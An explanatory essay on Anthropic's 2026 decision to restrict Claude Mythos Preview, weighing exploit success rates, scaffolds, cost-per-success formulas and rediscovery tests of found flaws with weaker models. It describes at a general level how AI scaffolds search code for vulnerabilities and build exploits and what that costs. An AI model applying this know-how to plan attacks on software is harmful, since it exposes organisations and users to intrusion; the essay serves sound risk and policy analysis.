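# Does withholding a frontier AI model reduce harm when earlier models can do the same with more search?

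## What is withheld when a frontier model is not released?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers usually sell access to such a model over the internet to anyone who can pay. Withholding a model means keeping it from general release after it has been trained, either from everyone or from all but chosen users. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it to only about fifty organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

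Critics soon objected that the decision prevented little, because older and cheaper models, some of them free to download, could do much of the same work with more attempts and better tools. Whether they are right depends partly on the step of an attack, because AI models are better at some steps than others.

### From a flaw to harm

An attack starts with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do something it shouldn't. The attacker has to find one and then check that it is real, since some reported vulnerabilities are false positives. Some kinds are easier to check than others. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that a standard tool confirmed errors in how a program handles its memory almost perfectly, but that they had no such tool for a login page that lets in the wrong person.

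Next the attacker needs an exploit, working code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The research group Epoch AI treats this as a separate ability from finding flaws, and an attacker needs both. Many real vulnerabilities never yield an exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model also found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. It did much better at taking full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account, and in nearly a dozen cases it did so by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities.

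Once attackers have an exploit, they must still get into a particular organisation's machines and move from there to something valuable without being noticed. The attack must also yield something, such as a ransom or data to sell. It is less clear how much Mythos Preview helps with these later steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that outside testers set it to attack a simulated company network, a job they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. It completed the attack, which no other frontier model had done. But the simulation lacked many of the defences that real networks have, and the model failed on another simulation that imitated industrial equipment.

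Access to a strong model can also matter for flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. An N-day is publicly known or already fixed, but still present on machines whose owners have not installed the update. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large part of real-world harm to N-days, because the fix shows an attacker where to look. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked out 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit for one of these succeeded.

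Such results depend on a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work, repeats attempts and checks results. Anthropic's was simple. It ran many copies of the model in isolated containers and pointed each at a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

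Search means using more attempts, computing power or tools on a task to make up for a lower chance of success per attempt. Anthropic relied on it with its best model, and critics argue that other people can do the same with weaker models.

### The decision of April 2026

Anthropic tied the restriction to a programme for defenders, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Nine of its eleven outside partners were large technology companies or security firms, namely Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants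 would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one). The terms limited partners to security work. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not block requests automatically, so that defenders could use the model's full abilities.

The main stated reason for withholding Mythos Preview was timing. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for automated software testing did. In the short run, they thought attackers might benefit more if developers released such models carelessly. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. On this argument, general access in April would have let attackers look for the same vulnerabilities while nearly all of them were still open. Logan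 Graham, who leads Anthropic's security testing team, estimated that rivals would match the model in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic hoped to create a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one.

Anthropic was more specific in May, when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits had been one of the primary motives for restricting it. They were most worried that the model could both turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete one. The clearest figures come from a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, had produced a working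 exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in 250. Both models were tested on a stripped-down copy without the browser's other layers of protection, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's computer.

The *System Card* states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model did not follow from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on dangerous capabilities. The decision was a matter of judgement, and outsiders had little to check it against. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had not published how often the model raised false alarms, so nobody could tell whether the showcased successes were typical. Some independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which reported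 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

### The critics' reply

The best-known version of the objection, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, appeared within two days of the announcement. Fort works at AISLE, which sells AI-based security services and so has a stake in the claim that a good system matters more than a restricted model. Fort took flaws Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, several of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them. In one test, all eight models spotted a serious flaw that Anthropic had presented as a flagship result. From this and AISLE's own work, Fort concluded that many cheap models searching everywhere would find more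 bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

Fort acknowledged that the tests were limited, since someone had already found the relevant code for the models and none of them had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Fort also granted that Mythos Preview stood apart in the creative part of building an exploit. So the two sides are partly talking about different steps. The critics' evidence is strongest on finding flaws, while Anthropic was mostly worried about the steps that follow.

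Whether more search can stand in for a better model depends on what was stopping attackers before. An attack is effort-limited if it is possible with the available skill and tools but takes more effort than attackers will put in. For example, a thief could try all thousand combinations on a three-dial bicycle lock in about an hour, but will usually take an unlocked bicycle instead. An attack is capability-limited if no practical amount of effort would achieve it with the skill and tools available, just as someone who can high-jump 1.2 metres will not clear two metres even in ten thousand tries.

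Much of computer security seems to deter attackers by making attacks laborious rather than impossible. According to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a motivated and well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems at any time in the past 20 years, but it often was not worth the effort. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences which work mainly by making an attack tedious may weaken considerably once a model can do the tedious parts, while those that put up a hard barrier should keep more of their value.

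If most attacks are limited by effort, older models with enough search can in principle carry them out, and withholding the newest one looks pointless, as critics argue. But that would also mean cost has been holding attackers back, so a model that makes each attack much cheaper could do a lot of damage without making anything newly possible. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits show how hard it is to separate making an attack possible from making it cheaper. A success rate under 1% is nearly useless to someone with one try, but someone who can pay for several hundred tries and recognise a success may well end up with an exploit.

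### Two months, then graded access

The withholding was shorter and less complete than the phrase "too dangerous to release" suggests. The main dates in 2026 are these:

- **24 February:** Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview.
- **7 April:** It announced the model and restricted it to the Glasswing participants.
- **9 June:** It released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class open to the general public, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported. A sister model, Mythos 5, went to selected partners only.
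- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported. The department ended the order on 30 June, by the record of Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures.
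- **June and August:** Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Anthropic, released the open-weight models GLM-5.2 (June) and GLM-5.3 (August).
- **6 October:** Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply for its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks.
- **November:** Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Nine weeks passed between the announcement and the first public release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts about four months, from February, when the company had finished training a model of this level. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported his count from a long post he wrote in October to answer a critic of the company.

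The model the public got in June was more restricted than the one partners had got in April. Anthropic described the June model, Fable 5, as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 has safety classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic had said in April that on strong general-release models it would block plainly malicious uses and, in many or most cases, exploit building. Since June, most people have therefore had access to a model of this class but not to all of its skill at attacking software. For the rest, they need vetted access, which a developer gives only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

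### Cost and publicity as motives

Some observers suspected that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly for reasons other than safety, and there is documentary evidence that cost was one of them. Before the launch, Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post about the model. The Information quoted its statement that the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was short of computing power. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and that it was already limiting customers' use at busy hours. The newsletter also speculated that Anthropic might want to keep rivals from learning from its best model, but noted that Google and Microsoft were among the partners.

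The evidence that publicity was a motive is weaker. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over harms that never materialised, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls, and some researchers called that a stunt. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified this time. Graham's remark to Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available is harder to interpret, but it makes the decision look less like a sacrifice. Amodei's October post makes it look more like one, since he wrote that Anthropic lost a good part of its lead by waiting, though he was defending the company against the charge that its talk of safety is a cover for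 making money.

Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% below the price of Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic therefore had both its safeguards and a much cheaper model to sell. The timing doesn't show which of the two it had been waiting for, and it was probably waiting for both.

The motive bears on how much harm the decision could have prevented. If Anthropic lacked the computers for a full release in April, the realistic alternative was a small, expensive release. That might not have limited the harm much, because an attacker needs only one account. Carlini and colleagues report that one of their more complicated Linux exploits cost under $2,000 and took the model less than a day. A price like that would have deterred ordinary customers sooner than a serious criminal group.

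## How can the harm that withholding prevents be calculated?

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not have done some other way. The debate is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known way of assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They focused on open-weight models, which some people wanted to restrict for fear of cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams. They argued that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is on Wikipedia, and found that six of the seven studies they checked had not fully analyzed marginal risk.

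Their framework has six steps. For exploits and a model like Mythos Preview, the steps look roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat. A lone criminal who wants an exploit for one company's website is a different threat from a state agency that wants one for every iPhone.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Attackers already have free hacking tools, human experts and a fallback model, the best model they can still use while the developer withholds the frontier one.
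3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates, several layers of protection and rewards for people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, meaning attacks that the frontier model makes possible or affordable and the fallback does not.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, for instance by using the same model to fix flaws first.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

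When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to automated vulnerability detection in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models low. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one, and they thought defenders could use such tools too. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By 2026 that assumption was no longer safe, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly to give defenders better access for a while.

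The fourth step is the hardest. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports scores on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits. The frontier model, Mythos Preview, scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. These scores don't show how much an attacker using one of the weaker models would have to spend on search to match Mythos Preview.

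### The cost of one success

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares cheap, unreliable models with expensive, reliable ones by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a model succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, a success costs 500 times as much as an attempt.

They designed the measure for tasks such as maths problems, where a benchmark has an answer key. Attackers have no answer key. They must work out which of the model's reported successes are real, and false positives cost them time or money. Adding this to the formula gives:

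expected cost of one success = (c + f·v) / p

In this formula, c is the cost of running one attempt, p is the chance that it succeeds, f is the average number of false reports per attempt, and v is the cost of checking one report. The formula leaves out the cost of checking the real success, which would add v only once.

An average can be misleading when an attacker has a limited budget, so it also helps to calculate the chance of at least one success in n attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

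The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works:

| | Fallback model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (c) | $2 | $20 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| False reports per attempt (f) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of checking a report (v) | $20 | $20 |
| Cost per success, model only | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per success, with checking | $11,000 | $1,100 |

If only model costs are counted, a success costs the same with either model, because the fallback needs ten times as many attempts but each one costs a tenth as much. This is the critics' argument in its simplest form. But when the cost of checking reports is included, an attempt costs $22 with either model, and the frontier model succeeds ten times as often.

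The number of attempts needed also depends on luck. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the fallback has only a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance would take about 1,500 attempts and $33,000 with the fallback, or about 150 attempts and $3,300 with the frontier model.

Suppose attackers go after a target only if a success is worth more to them than it costs. Withholding the frontier model then has these effects:

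| Value of the target to the attacker | Frontier model released | Frontier model withheld | Frontier model withheld and fallback's p is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Attack pays | Attack still pays, but costs ten times as much | Attack is impossible |
| $5,000 | Attack pays | Attack loses money | Attack is impossible |
| $500 | Attack loses money | Attack loses money | Attack is impossible |

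Withholding protects the $5,000 target, but it protects the $50,000 target only if the fallback has no chance of success. It makes no difference to the $500 target, which nobody would attack anyway.

If p is zero, the cost of a success is infinite, however cheap each attempt is, and the attack is capability-limited. For example, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that before Mythos Preview, a full attempt at a simulated multi-step attack cost only about £65, but no public model had completed the attack. The low price therefore doesn't show that patient attackers could already carry out the whole attack.

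A run of failures also doesn't prove that p is zero. Someone who tested the invented fallback model 1,000 times would have about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes. They might then call the attack impossible, although an attacker who spent $11,000 would get one exploit on average.

### Effort limits cut both ways

In the example, the attack on the $5,000 target is effort-limited. The fallback model could do it with enough search, but the attacker would lose money, so withholding still protects the target. Withholding can therefore be useful even when an attack is effort-limited.

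The harm that withholding prevents depends on how many targets are worth more than the $1,100 a success costs with the withheld model but less than the $11,000 it costs with earlier models. Suppose there are 100 targets worth $50,000 each, 1,000 worth $5,000 and 10,000 worth $500. Withholding protects the 1,000 targets worth $5,000. If a later model cut the cost of a success to $400, releasing it would expose the 10,000 targets worth $500 as well. If only five targets were worth $5,000, critics would be nearly right that withholding doesn't reduce harm.

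Small organisations far outnumber large ones, which is some reason to expect many targets in the middle. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack for about $0.70 in model costs. Human gangs had concentrated on large victims, with average payouts above $2 million, and the paper argues that automation would make smaller victims profitable. This prediction is based on the prototype's costs, not on a count of actual victims.

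Models can also make a target more profitable to attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that they reduce the cost of building exploits for little-used software and raise the profit from each one, for example through blackmail tailored to the victim. Withholding a frontier model would prevent the extra profit only if the fallback model was bad at this kind of work, and searching stolen files for embarrassing material probably doesn't require the best model.

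The two-cost picture may understate the effect on valuable targets because it assumes that attackers can pay for every profitable attack. A group with $110,000 to spend could expect ten successes with the fallback and 100 with the frontier model. If money or staff limits such groups, withholding reduces the number of attacks even on targets worth $50,000.

However, the gap between the two costs may be much smaller than in the example. Nearly all of it comes from checking reports, so if a scaffold could check a report for $1 instead of $20, a success would cost $1,500 with the fallback and about $1,000 with the frontier model, and withholding would protect very few targets. Cheaper models would help attackers much less than cheaper checking. If the fallback's cost per attempt fell from $2 to two cents, a success would still cost about $10,000, because people would have to check all the false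 reports.

This makes the critics' case stronger for flaws that a tool can confirm automatically, such as memory errors, than for flaws such as faulty logins.

The fallback can also be a human expert. Erol and colleagues count experts among the available options and measure a new model's contribution by how much it lowers the cost of the cheapest option. If a skilled person would build the exploit for $6,000, that is the cost to compare with $1,100, and withholding protects fewer targets than the comparison with the fallback model suggests.

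Attempts may also not be independent. Suppose the earlier model succeeds 0.4% of the time on half of all targets and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 0.2%, but it can't succeed on more than half of the targets, however much it searches. Reporting only the average would therefore overstate what search can do.

### Adding the head start

So far the calculation covers a single moment. But fallback models improve and rivals catch up, so withholding gives only a limited head start. Its value depends on what defenders do with the time, and on what other people could have done if they had been given the model too.

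One way to put this together is to add up harm over a fixed period, made up of the head start and some months after it:

net harm prevented = N·L·(T + s·D) − G·T

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of extra attacks per month that attackers would carry out with the frontier model but not with the fallback.
- L is the average harm from one of those attacks. It can be much larger than the attacker's profit.
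- T is the length of the head start in months, and D is the number of months counted after it.
- s is the share of the extra attacks that patches made during the head start prevent afterwards. It includes only patches that would have come later, or not at all, if everyone had got the model at once.
- G is the harm per month that people without access would have prevented if they had had the model.

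Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing the model would lead to 100 extra attacks a month, each doing $20,000 of harm. The head start lasts four months, harm is counted for another eight, and patches prevent a quarter of the attacks in those eight months. Withholding then prevents $8 million of harm during the head start and $4 million afterward, for a total of $12 million. The net benefit is $8 million if the people without access would have prevented $1 million of harm a month during the head start, and zero if they would have prevented $3 million a month.

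When defenders patch nothing during the head start, s is zero and the result depends only on whether N·L is larger than G. A longer head start then changes only the size of the benefit or harm, because the extra time has no value of its own unless defenders use it to patch.

Two formal studies from July 2026 support different parts of this expression. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a contest in which defenders must find a flaw, write and test a patch, distribute it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides the same AI model left defenders no better off and sometimes worse off, because their job still took longer. Defenders did better when they got the AI model first than when it was released publicly or withheld from everyone. However, the estimates of what each side could do came from a panel of language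 models. The study also treats defenders as a single player, so it can't show what happens to those left out of early access.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) focuses on that problem. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. In that case, withholding delays the volunteer more than the attackers Anthropic was worried about. But attackers with few resources also lack alternatives, so a general release would help them most. On this view, withholding would mostly prevent attacks by less capable criminals.

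Commey also works out how likely it is that defenders put the model to use before attackers get a substitute and before the developer releases it. If defenders deploy at an average rate μ per year, attackers get substitutes at a rate λ, and the early access lasts τ years, the chance is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

For example, if defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a year of early access succeeds about 11% of the time, and unlimited early access would do no better. In Commey's main scenario, defenders take about five months and attackers about a year. With those figures, the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the first public release in June would have been enough about a third of the time. This is only an illustration, because Commey assumed the figures and the June release came with safeguards.

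The theory also does not favour one policy in general. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32%. These shares mainly show how much the best policy depends on quantities that someone would have to measure, and they are not probabilities.

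### Many small steps

A well-known weakness of the whole approach is that large risks can build up in small steps if developers compare each model only with the last one. In the invented example, eight releases that each cut the cost of an exploit by a quarter would lower it from $11,000 to about $1,100. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release had changed little, but together the releases would have exposed every target worth between those two amounts to an attacker.

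The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the leading developers know about the problem. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out more bluntly that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. It also compares developers to laboratories that work carelessly with dangerous viruses, where one laboratory's carelessness does not excuse another's.

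The objection also applies to Anthropic's critics. When they argue that older models can already do this, they are comparing the new model with the latest baseline, and they could have made the same argument about almost every model in the series.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, also think a risky model may add risk even when a similar one is already available. They were criticising company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones, but their reasoning also applies to withholding a model. Total risk stays the same only if attackers know what the other model can do, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition seems especially doubtful for exploits, because an attacker could use a cheap model to search millions of lines of code and a better one to build exploits from what the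 first finds.

The best reply to the objection is to use different baselines for two different questions. The first is what a particular decision changes. The fallback model is the right baseline for this question, because Anthropic could not remove earlier models from use by withholding Mythos Preview. The second is how much risk there is in total and whether it is acceptable, which a comparison with earlier models can't answer. As the NTIA, a US government agency, said in a 2024 report, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

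The second question needs a fixed baseline, such as the harm attackers could do before they had modern AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk in particular scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small companies, without significant use of AI, and then adds the effect of AI. The cost model can do the same if it uses the cost of an exploit before AI instead of the fallback's cost. Results should be in attacks or dollars rather than percentages. For example, heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so the same percentage increase in both would mean many more deaths from heart attacks (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

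Developers have not agreed on a baseline for measuring the harm a model adds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline in 2025 when it assessed a model before adding safeguards, while Meta asked whether a model allowed outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies at least state which kind of baseline they use. Otherwise, a developer can make a model look safer by changing the baseline.

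The two questions can have different answers for the same model. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the critics' own evidence should make people more worried, because if older models can find serious flaws with more search, the ability is already widespread. This is a good argument for spending more on defence, but a weaker one for withholding one more model, since the same evidence suggests that attackers have alternatives.

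A limit on total risk would have to cover all developers, because one company can't hold the total down while its rivals keep releasing models. It would also have to treat open-weight models more strictly, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns developers against justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. Each open-weight release permanently improves the fallback model available to attackers, which reduces how much harm withholding the next model can prevent.

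## Can earlier models find the same flaws if they search for longer?

The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost $50, but Anthropic's full search cost $20,000, and anyone looking for the flaw would have had to budget for something like the full amount. Carlini and colleagues report that the search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

In a file-by-file search like this, an earlier model could be worse at deciding where to look, or it could look at the right code and not notice the flaw. When others tried to repeat Anthropic's finds, the flaws were already public and the testers knew exactly where they were. The tests differ mainly in how much of this the testers told the model.

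Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published one large comparison in which nobody knew the flaws beforehand. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a tester can feed data into a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. That is a little more than twice as many per run, but Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, which Carlini and colleagues don't report, Opus 4.6 caused about twice as many of these crashes per dollar.

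That is good evidence for the critics, and it comes from the company they were criticising. But many mild crashes are not useful to an attacker. A second pass with Opus 4.6 would also find some of the same crashes again, so its advantage per dollar would shrink as the search went on.

### Starting from the right function

The test at AISLE gave the models the most help. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, it used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, that let an outsider take over a server through its file-sharing service. Fort gave the models only the function (a short, named block of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw and told them that the function handled data from the network. All eight models found the flaw in a single call without tools, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

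The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it appears only when several conditions hold at once. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole chain, and Kimi K2 got part of the way. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw very well, called the OpenBSD code robust. The prompts also contained hints. Fort's list of limitations, as quoted by a reader on Hacker News, gives the example "consider wraparound behavior", which is a large part of the answer for the OpenBSD flaw.

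A model used to find flaws must also recognize when code doesn't have them. Shortly after Fort published the results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the unrepaired code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b correctly reported no flaw in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time.

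A model that flags both the safe and the unsafe version hasn't distinguished between them. The score of eight out of eight is therefore weaker evidence of these models' ability than it first seems. Fort largely accepted this, and replied that a good system has to catch such false alarms before they reach a person.

### From a function to a file

The OpenBSD function takes up 179 of the file's 4,461 lines, so giving a model only the function removes about 96% of the reading. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs for each of the two flaws. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of the 80 runs. In another 18, it mentioned the function but put a different suspicion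 first. Semgrep has a commercial interest in showing that narrowing the search is valuable, because it sells tools that pick out suspicious code.

When Semgrep supplied only the function, results improved sharply. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the FreeBSD flaw eight times out of eight.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but let the model narrow the search within it. Vidoc sells a security product too. The tests ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, a free coding tool. The model first planned how to split the file into parts, 42 of them in the FreeBSD case. A separate copy then examined each part and could look at other files to check possible flaws. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three of their runs. Neither fully identified the FFmpeg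 flaw or one in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

A third test gave models the file and tools for searching it, but no plan for splitting it up. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had found or probably found with Mythos Preview, with three attempts per model at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of its 18 attempts, which cost $61 in total. A Claude model succeeded once, and its attempts cost $88. Kimi K2 never succeeded, and its attempts cost $3.50. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but its methods section lists the identifier of Opus 4, a model from May 2025, so this result is probably weak evidence of what the best Claude models of spring 2026 could do.

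The OpenBSD flaw shows best how the results change with the amount of help:

| What the model received | Test | Result on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The function, with context and sometimes hints | Fort | One of eight models explained it fully |
| The function only | Semgrep | Opus 4.6 named at least two of its three conditions in 8 of 8 runs, GPT-5.4 in 6 of 8, Gemini 3.1 Pro in none |
| The file, which the model first split into parts | Vidoc Security | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none of 3 |
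| The whole file at once | Semgrep | One of 40 runs named at least two conditions |
| The whole file, with search tools | David and Gervais | None of nine attempts found it |

Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's, probably because Vidoc's scaffold made the model look closely at each part, though the prompts differed in other ways too. This supports Fort's claim that the system around a model matters greatly. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found something similar, according to *Mythos vs harness* by Aikido, which also sells security tools. Opus 4.6 passed four times as many tests in the best scaffold they tried as in the worst. But GPT-5.4 failed in the same scaffold that worked for Opus 4.6, so a scaffold can't make up for every weakness in a model.

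Vidoc's figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost of finding the OpenBSD flaw with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. An attacker who didn't know which file to examine might have had to scan a thousand of them, as Anthropic did. At up to $30 a file, that would cost at most $30,000, which is in the same range as Anthropic's bill. The estimate is shaky, because three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. Still, it suggests that a serious attacker could have afforded to find this flaw with Opus 4.6, but it doesn't suggest that the search would have been much cheaper than with Mythos Preview.

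For other flaws, more attempts may not help as much. David and Gervais report that models often settled early on a plausible suspicion elsewhere in the file and missed the real flaw. If a model settles on the same wrong suspicion every time, more runs will mostly produce the same mistake. However, three attempts are too few to show that this happens, because a model that succeeds one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.

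*Will It Mythos?* (2026), by the developer Joe Cooper, covers a wider set of flaws. Cooper suspected that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back because of its cost, and wanted to know whether other models could do the same work. Cooper tested them on nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, all apparently too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model was told which file contained the flaw and could read the rest of the code, but got no hint about what was wrong. The best models found four. A reader's summary on Hacker News lists five models with that score, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.

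Cooper concluded that the flaws were harder to find than expected. The test was slightly generous to the other models, because Cooper used only flaws that Opus could recognise when pointed straight at them. But each model had just one run per flaw, so this was a poor test of search. One small sign that repetition helps is that Gemma 4, a free model from Google, also found four of the nine flaws after getting extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing.

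### The needle in the haystack

Semgrep objects that tests like AISLE's isolate the flawed code before asking a model to find the flaw. It argues that rediscovering a known flaw this way means little unless the tester also reports how many false positives the model produced. The objection is fair for every test that gives the model the flawed function. It is weaker for tests that give the model a whole file, because a real search can go through every file, but even these tests leave out the work of examining the other files.

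Fort's reply, *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that sends every file of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels through cheap models. It prompts them for possible flaws, then has models vote on which are real. It found real flaws this way, including the one in FreeBSD, without anyone choosing the code beforehand.

An outside test gives a better idea of what such a scan produces. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who teaches a course on building such systems, ran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough for a home computer. Gemma 4 31B listed 157 possible flaws, and the voting reduced these to 30. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw in question. The other model, GPT-OSS-20b, listed the right flaw, but the vote on it was split, so the program dropped it.

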